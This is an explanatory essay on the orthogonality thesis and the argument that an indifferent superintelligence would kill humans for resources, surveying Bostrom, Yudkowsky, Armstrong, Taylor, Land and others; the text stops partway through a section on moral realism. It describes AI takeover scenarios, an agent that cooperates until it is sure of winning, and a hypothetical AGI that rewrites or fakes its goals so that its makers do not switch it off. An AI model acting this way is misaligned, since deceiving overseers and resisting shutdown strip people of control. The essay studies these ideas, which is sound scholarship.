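# The orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligence would eliminate humans out of indifference

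## What do the orthogonality thesis and the elimination claim say?

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, meaning that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any ultimate goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, and it has come up regularly in debates about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence ever since.

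The orthogonality thesis is best known for its use in an argument about human extinction. According to that argument, a machine far cleverer than any person would not need to hate people to kill them. It would kill them if it had some other goal, if their land, energy and bodies were useful for reaching it, and if its goals gave no weight to human survival. The conclusion, called the elimination claim here, is that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would kill them because that would serve its goals better.

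The thesis is only about what is possible, so it takes several more premises to conclude, as the claim does, that a superintelligence would eliminate humans. The two are easy to confuse because the same writers often defend both.

### Intelligence, goals and the two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at predicting, planning, and finding the means to a given end, which does not include having good values. John Danaher, in the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), explains this choice with the example of a man whose great desire is to count every blade of grass in the world. Some philosophers would call the man irrational for wanting this, but an economist would typically ask only whether his desires are consistently ordered and whether he acts on them. Bostrom's usage is close to the economist's, but it also requires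 an intelligent agent to be good at getting what it wants.

An earlier paper, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defines superintelligence as any intellect that is far better than the cleverest people at nearly everything, from dealing with others to doing original science, and that also surpasses them in "general wisdom". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, doesn't qualify because it was clever at only one thing. The scientific community doesn't qualify either. It can do things no single scientist can, but it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it. The word "wisdom" fits poorly with the 2012 paper, because if wisdom included caring about the right things, a superintelligence would be good by definition and there would be little left to argue about. The elimination argument needs "superintelligence" to mean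 only an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain of thought, whatever it uses that thinking for.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with something else it values. A person who saves money to buy a house has an instrumental goal (the money), and the house may well be instrumental too, as a means to comfort or a family life. Danaher notes that Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, never defines "final goal", and he takes it to mean the goal to which the agent tailors everything else it does. This definition fits an imagined machine with an explicit goal written into it, and most of the examples in this literature are such machines. It fits people much less well. Bostrom concedes that humans have competing drives and ideals, often with no obvious top goal and perhaps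 with none at all.

In Bostrom's first thesis, an agent's intelligence and its final goals are "orthogonal axes", so that possible agents can differ in either one independently of the other. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Each point on this graph combines a level of intelligence with a final goal, and some possible agent corresponds to it. In other words, Bostrom writes, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal".

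The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal because it would lack the memory. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as minor restrictions, and they don't rule out his examples: an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines; one that calculates decimal places of pi without end; and one that maximizes the number of paperclips in the whole region of space and time it could ever affect. All three could be highly intelligent. The paperclip maximizer, for example, could understand physics, economics and human psychology better than anyone alive and use all of it to make paperclips.

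Bostrom gives such odd examples mainly to break people's habit of judging how different two minds are by the differences they see among humans. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, though they seem very different to us, have nearly identical brains and are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind need not share anything they have in common, including concern about food, injury, reputation or offspring, and no general rule guarantees that it will acquire such concerns as it becomes more intelligent.

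In his second thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue several of the same instrumental values, because attaining them would help an agent succeed in many different situations, and would do so for "a wide range of final goals". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The sand-counter and the paperclip maximizer have different final goals, but both would do better with more energy and computing power, and worse if somebody switched them off. The thesis builds on what the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems.

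### The atoms

The most quoted sentence in this debate is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter in a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008, and it already appears in the draft dated 31 August 2006. The passage is about molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with such machinery could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and that this would be fatal for people unless the goal took account of the effect on them.

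The idea that a superintelligence might kill humans for their atoms had appeared by March 1999. A contributor to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, argued that a superintelligence would move on to such exotic physics that it would hardly care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) disagreed, replying that if it were better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could die, unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical.

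Two years later, Yudkowsky (2001) turned the same idea into a scenario called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky listed converting human bodies into computing matter among the subgoals that would "converge", meaning they would arise under many different final goals. He added that the gain from converting everything might be extremely small, but an AI whose goals placed no value on how things were currently arranged would still prefer total conversion.

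The 2001 text is less alarming than its most famous descendant. In it, Yudkowsky insisted that a convergent subgoal has no "magical power" to override other goals, and that an AI that valued people would see that destroying them defeated its purpose. The catastrophe would require the AI's makers to give it the mathematical problem as a final goal, perhaps its only one, a mistake he attributed to "sheer gibbering stupidity". So already in 2001, the danger depended on somebody first building a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

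Paperclips first appeared in print in the same role in a 2003 paper by Bostrom. He imagined a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system and gives it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, explains why the example is so trivial. Nobody is likely to build such a machine, and people don't have strong feelings about paperclips as they do about curing cancer or winning wars, so readers can focus on the structure of the case, in which people die even though the machine works competently and bears no malice.

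"Indifference" here means that the machine has no final goal for or against human survival. Humans can still matter to it a great deal as means or as obstacles. Bostrom mentions both roles in a footnote, where he says that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the route from the orthogonality thesis to the elimination claim looks like this:

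1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. Real systems may well get final goals that give human survival no weight.
3. Most such goals are served by resources and by freedom from interference.
4. A superintelligence could take these against human resistance.
5. Taking them would kill humans.
6. Nothing else gives the superintelligence enough reason to hold back.

If all six premises are true, a superintelligence may well eliminate humans. The conclusion can't be stronger than "may well" because premise 2 is no stronger than that.

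The orthogonality thesis supplies only premise 1. Bostrom says the thesis makes most combinations of intelligence and goal *logically* possible, and he declines to infer that any particular goal would be easy to install in practice. The LessWrong entry *orthogonality thesis* bases one of its arguments on the size of the space of possible minds, which includes minds "with almost any kind of goal". This supports premise 1 but does not show which of those minds human engineers will build.

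The thesis also allows a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, on the same grounds as one devoted to paperclips, and Bostrom mentions both. It contradicts the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be bound to turn out benevolent. Anyone who held that belief could reject premise 2 without looking at any AI system. Without that belief, premise 2 depends on how people build AI and what goals that process produces. Bostrom also thinks a superintelligence that values only digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to make than one with humane values, but this is a separate claim about engineering, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't support.

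In March 2016, Yudkowsky put his case to the economist Bryan Caplan as four statements and asked which of them he denied. The first was orthogonality, including the remark that AIs are "not automatically nice". The second was instrumental convergence, with the point about atoms restated as an opportunity cost, since keeping people alive means making fewer paperclips. The third was that AIs might gain capability very fast or come to far outclass humans, and the fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, accepted the second statement and rejected the third. He also objected to the inference, arguing that nothing is automatically nice, including humanity, so this was "a flimsy reason to worry". He thought Yudkowsky's first statement needed to be that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".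 Caplan found that plausible too, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose.

A reader commented that Caplan had conceded more than he realized. If a paperclip maximizer is dangerous without any ill will, then dangerous AIs could come about by accident, without a wicked government. The reader was right, but this doesn't refute Caplan's logical point. A paperclip maximizer is dangerous *given* its goal, and premise 2 concerns how likely anyone is to produce a system with such a goal.

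Premise 3 draws on the instrumental convergence thesis but goes slightly further than Bostrom's wording. He refers to "a wide range" of final goals, which need not be most of them.

Premise 4 is assumed here for the sake of argument. Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to stop it. Caplan in effect doubts this premise when he rejects Yudkowsky's third statement, and readers who share his doubt have a reason to dismiss the whole argument early. But the dispute over indifference presupposes such power and is about what a superintelligence would do with it.

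Premise 5 does not follow from premise 4. In the same passage, Bostrom says an unrivalled superintelligence could kill other agents, persuade them to behave differently, or block their attempts to interfere. A person can therefore expect an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control that humans can no longer reverse, without expecting human extinction.

Bostrom's own conclusion in 2012 is more careful than the slogan about atoms. An agent that values only digits of pi would have reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself if it could. Yet it might be possible, he allows, to arrange matters so that its best way of getting more digits is to promote human welfare or do what its makers intended. The danger is that the arrangement may not last. If and when the agent expects more digits from destroying the human species than from continuing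 to cooperate, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Written as a condition, with E for the expected number of digits, the agent turns on humanity when

E(digits if it destroys humanity) > E(digits if it cooperates).

Human lives matter in this comparison only through their effect on the expected number of digits. That is why, in the 1999 email, even a slight advantage was enough reason to kill everyone. If cooperation added even one expected digit, the agent would keep everyone alive instead. The comparison can also change over time while the goal stays the same. A weak agent that attacks will probably lose and then calculate no more digits, so it has good reason to behave well at first. Yudkowsky told Caplan to expect this pattern, with no sign of trouble until the AI was almost certain of winning.

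Bostrom compares only two options, but a real agent would have more. It might confine people, buy them off, or leave them alone and look for its materials elsewhere. The elimination claim holds only if the agent ranks destroying humanity above all of these, which is what premise 6 has to establish. Bostrom does not argue that an agent always would. He warns designers that if a superintelligence treats people well only because doing so currently serves some other goal, this does not guarantee that it will act safely later.

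## Why think that any goal can go with any level of intelligence?

The elimination argument begins with the premise that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. The simplest support for this premise is a formula from decision theory. An expected-utility maximizer, an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value by its own goals, follows this rule:

choose the action a that maximizes Σ P(s|a) × U(s), summing over all outcomes s.

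P(s|a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome s if it takes action a, and U(s) is a number representing how much the agent values that outcome.

Suppose the agent can use a field for either a paperclip factory or an orchard. It thinks the factory has a 90% chance of producing a million paperclips and the orchard an 80% chance of producing 10,000 apples, and that otherwise it will get nothing. If U counts paperclips, the factory scores 900,000 and the orchard zero. If U counts apples, the factory scores zero and the orchard 8,000, so the agent plants trees. Its forecasts are the same in both cases. Its knowledge of steel, soil and weather goes into P, and its skill at thinking up plans goes into the search for a, and both still work with a different U.

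Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, calls the thesis "trivially true" in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) of an AI that works this way and takes its U from its programmers, since they could replace it with another. But he adds that many possible designs don't work this way. Neural networks don't have to, and people don't. The formula also ignores the time and computation that thinking takes. Real agents can't work through every outcome of every action in a world as complicated as ours, so they approximate, and their approximations may not divide neatly into a P and a U.

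How much the formula supports therefore depends on what "could" means in the premise. It might mean any of these:

- Logical possibility: some agent we can coherently describe combines high intelligence with the goal.
- Physical possibility: such an agent could exist in our universe, with its limits on computing power.
- No extra difficulty: such an agent need be no more complicated or less efficient than an equally intelligent agent with another goal, unless the goal itself is harder to achieve.
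- Likelihood: the ways in which people actually build AI would often produce such agents.

The formula shows that any goal can logically go with any level of intelligence, which is all that Bostrom claims. How likely each combination is matters much more to anyone who wants to know what will happen. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of the thesis of claiming only the bare possibility when challenged, but at other times writing as if we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Bostrom's wording doesn't make this mistake, but anyone who cites the thesis by itself as evidence that AI will be hostile does.

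### Belief and desire

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that a belief never moves anyone to act without the help of a desire. Two people may believe that it is about to rain, but only the one who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the ..." If he was right, learning every fact would not be enough to give a machine a wish to keep people alive.

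Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that anyone who held those beliefs would have to want certain things. Hume denies that the beliefs would produce the wants. Philosophers still dispute this, so Bostrom also describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent and never form the beliefs that would motivate it by themselves. Or it might be so unlike humans that nothing in it works like human beliefs and desires.

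A defender needs only one of these arguments. The appeal to alien minds is the weakest, because Bostrom has to add that somebody could build such a system to pursue any given goal, which is what the objector doubts.

Bostrom's argument also depends partly on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at things like forecasting and planning. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at forecasting and planning. Bostrom likewise allows that an agent could have these skills but lack the faculty for grasping moral facts. This leaves open whether a superintelligence that did grasp them would act on them.

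Yudkowsky's entry *orthogonality thesis* on the explanatory website Arbital relies on a less disputed idea of Hume's, the distinction between statements about what is and what ought to be. "How many paperclips will result if I do this?" is a factual question, and so is "Which plan would produce the most?" A paperclip maximizer could choose its actions by answering only these two questions. It could take a person apart for materials without ever considering the value of human life, and so without disagreeing with anyone about it.

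A sceptic may object that a programmer could also make a machine that believes 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody concludes that a superintelligence could be hopeless at arithmetic. But false arithmetic would make a machine's forecasts worse whatever it was trying to do, whereas a machine that wants paperclips can know as well as anyone which plans lead to paperclips. Yudkowsky concedes that the comparison with arithmetic weakens one of his own arguments, the one from the number of possible minds.

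### From AIXI to machines that people could build

Armstrong's paper is the most systematic defence of the thesis. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. He then defends the thesis for all other goals in three steps, each closer to practice than the last.

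He starts with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI learns from its surroundings and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, and in theory no other agent does better by more than a constant. The method works for any reward signal. AIXI can't run on a real computer, and its computable versions need absurd amounts of computing power, so the example supports only the logical possibility of combining any goal with high intelligence.

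Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl, one of the computable versions of AIXI, can care only about its own sense data, including its reward. If we attached the reward to a device that counts paperclips, the agent would want a high reading on the device, and might tamper with it to get one. We can choose the agent's reward freely, but that isn't quite the same as choosing what it will want from the world.

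Armstrong extends the argument from ideal agents to physically possible ones by imagining that an agent like AIXI is asked to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G as effectively as possible. If the designer could succeed, such an AI is possible, even though the designer itself is not. Anyone who disagrees must hold that for some G the designer would fail despite its unlimited intelligence. They must also hold that a human society would fail, even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive, and that no course of training or evolution could produce such an AI. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he admits that they all follow from a single one, that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist. They are therefore not independent evidence against the denial, but they show how much it commits someone to. For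 example, it implies that a human society that badly wanted G could not pursue it effectively, which is very hard to believe if G is making paperclips.

His second step is about AIs roughly as capable as people. Human goals vary enormously. His examples include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and self-cannibals. Among scientists, he contrasts the humanitarian Darwin with Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. He reasons that if we can build human-level AI at all, we can probably give it any goal that some human has had.

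For stranger goals he suggests several tricks, one of them modelled on a gunman, who can make a victim do almost anything without reducing the victim's intelligence. A programmer could build a system in which a simple routine checks progress towards G and punishes the capable part when progress stalls. The system as a whole would then pursue G, although the capable part would never have wanted G for itself.

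Armstrong considers the last step, to superhuman AI, the most vulnerable, because the process that leads to a superintelligence might not be able to reach every goal. But he thinks it very unlikely that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. A designer who wanted the machine to pursue G would use every available trick to stop it drifting away from that goal, and convergence would require all of those tricks to fail.

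He also argues from oracles, which are superintelligent systems that only answer questions. If somebody connected an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could ask what each possible action would lead to and then take the one that best served G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who denies the thesis would have to deny that anyone could build such an oracle, or that its predictions would be useful to an AI with certain goals.

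Armstrong does not regard this as proof. He claims that his arguments make it more plausible that people could build superintelligent agents with almost any goal. For designers, he says, the lesson is mainly a warning that intelligence won't produce good goals by itself. A given team using particular methods will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and we can't infer from his arguments how often such teams would miss the goals they aim for.

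### The alien who pays for paperclips

The entry *orthogonality thesis* argues that an agent with a strange goal need not be slower or clumsier than its rivals. In its example, an alien comes to Earth and credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would study metallurgy, build factories, and remember to grow food, since we would need to eat to keep making paperclips.

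An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, with no alien involved, would face the same practical problem, and the reasoning that worked for us would work for it. It wouldn't need natural curiosity to do science, as long as it could see that the results would help it make paperclips later.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form says that for any goal, an intelligent agent that pursues it is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. This allows for goals that no one could achieve. For example, we wouldn't know where to begin if we were paid to make a certain cryptographic code for the quantum state of the universe come out as zero. The strong form would be false if an agent could want paperclips only by having a mental defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they were,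 and if that defect made it less intelligent than people who made paperclips for pay.

The alien story shows convincingly that planning is no harder for the agent than for us. It doesn't settle whether a mind can hold the goal for its own sake as easily as it can follow it for money.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in comments under the entry. He saw only one robust argument for the thesis, which was about agents with unlimited computing power and, he wrote, "doesn't speak to efficiency". He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes that tended to promote their own spread, and it might have to spend effort suppressing them. An agent whose goal was simply to spread could avoid some of that effort. He also suggested that the best learning algorithms might only be able to optimize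 their own sense data, as AIXI does, and that directing them at anything else might always make them less efficient.

Christiano did not think a small loss of efficiency would change much. In a toy model of two projects racing to take over the world, with a good deal of luck involved, he estimated that a project with a 5% disadvantage in productivity would still win about 48% of the time. He noted that luck could average out over a longer race, making the disadvantage matter more. He also thought that if some goals would make a superintelligence too inefficient, a complicated goal like human welfare was more likely to be among them than making paperclips. The failure of the strong form of the thesis might therefore be bad for people.

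### A paperclip maximizer that stops wanting only paperclips

Bostrom's own exceptions, such as the mind that wants to be stupid, have little to do with a superintelligence that wants paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by the economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the mathematician Olle Häggström, gives a more awkward example because its story is about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that starts out wanting paperclips.

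The machine starts below human-level intelligence and cares only about paperclips. It makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more of them. When it reaches human level, it realizes that its interests conflict with its programmers' and that the programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer switch it off, and the programmers can work this out too. So it rewrites its utility function, the U in the formula, to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. This serves its original goal because it will make more paperclips if people leave it running.

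Next the AI notices that everyone else still has reason to fear it, and it changes the weights again, to a third each for paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. It reads about AIs that pretend to be friendly until they are strong enough to attack, guesses that its programmers suspect it of the same thing, and rewrites its code so that people can check its goals. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but by then it no longer wants to. It spends resources searching itself for any hidden mechanism that might switch it back to its old goals.

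Miller and colleagues count this as a violation of the thesis because the machine changed its goal once it became intelligent enough to see the advantage of doing so. This makes sense only if the machine expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe.

They therefore separate two claims. The first is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *any* environment, and the story is a counterexample to it. The second is that for almost any such pair there is *some* environment in which they go together, and the story does not contradict it. (They call these the strong and weak theses. Arbital's distinction is a different one, about difficulty.) They accept that the full thesis holds for an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent and has no need to care how others treat it.

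In Miller and colleagues' example, the machine changes its goals while it is still weak and already has the new goals by the time it is strong. A defender of the elimination argument therefore can't answer the example just by saying that the argument is about a superintelligence nobody can resist. A better reply is that, as Miller and colleagues say, faking the change would have served the machine's original goal even better. Whether the machine really changes its goals depends on how well people can inspect it. The example gives designers a reason to work on inspection, but no assurance that a superintelligence will have come to care about people as it became more powerful.

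### Do beliefs and goals come apart?

Nearly all of these arguments treat what an agent believes and what it wants as separate parts. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that real minds divide up this way. She contrasts orthogonality with "diagonality", the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, and rejects both diagonality and the strong form of orthogonality. She thinks growing intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading all agents to the same ones.

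Her main argument is about real agents, which all have limited computing power. None of them can apply the expected-utility formula exactly, and the simpler ones will have inconsistent preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, only poorer. More intelligent agents will tend to remove such inconsistencies. So agents approach the consistent utility function U in the formula as they become more intelligent, and we can't assume that U was there from the start and stayed fixed.

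This is a good reason not to treat the formula as a description of every mind. It is much weaker evidence about which goals a superintelligence could have, because requiring consistency doesn't favour goals about any particular subject. When a commenter on Arbital brought up circular preferences, Yudkowsky replied that we could exclude them and both friendly agents and paperclip maximizers would still be possible.

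Taylor has a second argument, which is mathematical. In slightly generalized form it goes like this. Let P(w) be the probability an agent gives to the world being in state w, and let U(a,w) be the value, to that agent, of taking action a in that state. Multiply each probability by some positive factor k(w), and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Then divide the values in each state by the same k(w). Summing over all w,

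Σ [k(w)P(w)/Z] × [U(a,w)/k(w)] = (1/Z) × Σ P(w)U(a,w).

The factors cancel, so the new agent ranks its actions in the same order as the old one. For example, an agent that gives a flood half the odds its neighbour does, but cares twice as much about everything that happens in a flood, will behave just like the neighbour. We can therefore redescribe a difference in values as a difference in beliefs. Since beliefs depend on intelligence, Taylor infers that values probably do too. She thinks the alien story illustrates this, because it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief about who is paying, and a more intelligent agent would keep revising that belief.

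This argument is weaker than her argument from limited computation, as she acknowledges. It shows that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour alone. But a paperclip maximizer would be equally dangerous under any description of its beliefs and values that fits its behaviour.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is harder to answer. An agent has to define its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and intelligent agents revise their picture of the world. Paperclips are a much less natural category for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics than for creatures that handle paper. One commenter on Arbital wondered whether a paperclip maximizer might broaden its idea of a paperclip after learning that static electricity can hold paper together. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new picture of the world,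 and she takes this to show that goals and intelligence are correlated.

She also gives a reason to doubt Armstrong's oracle. Researchers have proposed many designs that separate prediction from goals, but they keep finding ways for the predictor to develop goals of its own, such as manipulating events so that its forecasts come true. If so, we may not be able to build a predictor without goals and attach the one we choose. But a predictor that develops goals nobody gave it is hardly evidence that intelligence leads to benevolence.

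A defender of the elimination argument can concede that some goals are unavailable at some levels of intelligence, as long as some of the goals open to a superintelligence give no weight to human survival. Taylor doesn't deny that some do, and she says explicitly that her thesis doesn't make superintelligences morally good. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, commented that alignment looks "as important as ever" provided that mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values.

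### Intelligence as the only lasting goal

Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees away from diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what that number measures. Nick Land, the British philosopher who inspired many of her thoughts on the subject, takes the fully diagonal view. His post "Against Orthogonality" survives in long quotations in Malcolm Pollack's blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). Land claims that Omohundro's basic drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes" rather than serving some further goal. He writes that nature has only ever produced a final value through the "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that something useful as a means grew until creatures wanted it for itself. Land argues that because intelligence improves every other means, the drive to become more intelligent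 is the one goal that can last.

Pollack finds the historical claim plausible, but he points out that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, including loving his neighbour. This is a good objection, because the origin of a goal doesn't determine whether it can last. Parental love may have evolved because it spread the parents' genes, yet adoptive parents don't love their children for the sake of anyone's genes.

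In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay defending Land's position, the author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is logically possible but doubts that it would survive competition. The maximizer would have to keep translating between physics and "a leaky, macro-scale monkey-abstraction of bent wire", refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that don't have these burdens.

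The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer could pursue intelligence as a means while it had rivals, then turn to paperclips. The essay's author answers that selection would also test how well the maximizer's motives held up when it reflected on them or faced surprises. This could be true, but the essay doesn't estimate how large a disadvantage the maximizer would have, and a small one might have little effect on the outcome, as in Christiano's race.

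It is also unclear that competition would favour intelligence in particular. One commenter on the 2026 essay gave the example of ants, which have done extremely well without being intelligent. Miller and colleagues describe a world of many AGIs with the same technology and scarce resources, in which the slightest disadvantage is fatal and nobody can agree to compete less. They too expect the survivors to give up almost all their original goals, but to replace them with whatever goals best win over other agents.

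The essay's author admits that a single system might win outright before selection had time to act, and calls this "the real crux". The elimination argument assumes a superintelligence with that kind of power. Humans would be no safer if Land were right, because a machine that wanted only more intelligence would not value our survival as a final goal and would have an obvious use for our matter as computing hardware. The author also accepts that love for humans doesn't follow from Land's view.

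### Evolved values

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen also denies that intelligence and values are separable, but his conclusion is comforting. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. Natural selection has given them internal checks that steer them away from fatal mistakes. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. These checks influence what animals notice and learn as well as what they do. Vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Knowledge and values evolved together, so he says that "evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden".

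He thinks artificial agents need something similar because of the frame problem, which is that an agent can't examine everything that might turn out to matter. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is much messier than chess, so an agent with a single rigid goal and no prior sense of what was relevant would never finish thinking.

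Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid this by learning plausible continuations from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values in the process. He says a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production would have zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material. He allows a possible exception for a model that had read the commentary on Bostrom's thought experiment, as any model trained on a large part of the internet probably has.

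The frame problem is a serious objection to an agent that calculates the value of every possible future, but defenders only need an agent that approximates well enough to be dangerous. Such an agent could use shortcuts suited to its own goal, because what counts as relevant always depends on some purpose. A paperclip maximizer would have to notice steel, electricity and people who might interfere, but it could do so without sharing our reasons for caring about people. Chess programs already manage those 10⁸⁸ sequences by using shortcuts that serve only to win at chess. Heylighen would say that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that open-ended problems are different. He would be right, but an agent facing open-ended problems has more need of some values to guide its attention, and those values don't have to be humane.

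His own account of language models gives the orthogonality thesis some support. He calls them "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from whoever is using them. He also wants developers to add guardrails, because a user might ask for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note. If a model's knowledge were inseparable from good values, the model would refuse such requests without special training. A system that can use the same knowledge of chemistry to help a teacher or a terrorist looks like a fairly good example of intelligence that can serve different goals.

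Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about which goals are likely. A model trained on billions of human documents may well start out much closer to human values than a mind picked at random from all possible minds. How close it stays depends on what further training it gets.

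## Would a superintelligence discover moral truths and act on them?

Heylighen bases his objection on values that humans happen to have acquired. According to an older objection, some values are correct whoever holds them, and a mind much cleverer than ours would find out which. It would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and so it wouldn't do it. Spelled out, the objection has three premises:

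1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.

The first premise is moral realism. The third comes from motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motive to do it. If all three premises are true, a superintelligence will end up acting morally whatever goal people give it.

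The objection assumes that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence could discover them by thinking, and that knowing them would make it change its behavior. It fails if any of these assumptions is false. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His example is an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go and which has calculated that killing all humans would improve its chances. It could easily work out that the killings would break the Ten Commandments. Häggström expects it to react with "Yes, but so what", unless the commandments are objectively binding, the machine can learn that they are, and learning it compels the machine to obey.

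### Could a machine find out what is right?

The case for realism starts from how people think and argue about morality. Most of us believe that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. When a society abolishes slavery, it seems to have corrected a mistake, not just changed its tastes. Realism easily explains both intuitions. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted moral realism or leaned towards it, against 26% for anti-realism. This doesn't prove that realism is true, but it does show that the first premise is a mainstream view among specialists.

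The usual argument for the second premise compares morality with mathematics. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that a correct proof gives the same result whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial produces it. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them. She doesn't call agreement certain, because what the truths are and how anyone discovers them would remain open questions.

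Human intelligence gives the comparison some support. Natural selection shaped our brains for surviving and raising children, yet we can use them to do number theory. A machine able to take over the world would presumably need to know calculus, that no bachelor can be married, and much else that can't be learned by observation alone. It would be odd if it could reason about all these subjects but not about ethics.

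Defenders of the objection can also argue that being able to imagine a paperclip maximizer, a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips, tells us little about what to expect from a superintelligence. We can equally well imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, and a few very clever people do reject it. Yet we don't infer that a superintelligence might be a creationist, because we expect a mind that reasons well in general to get evolution right too.

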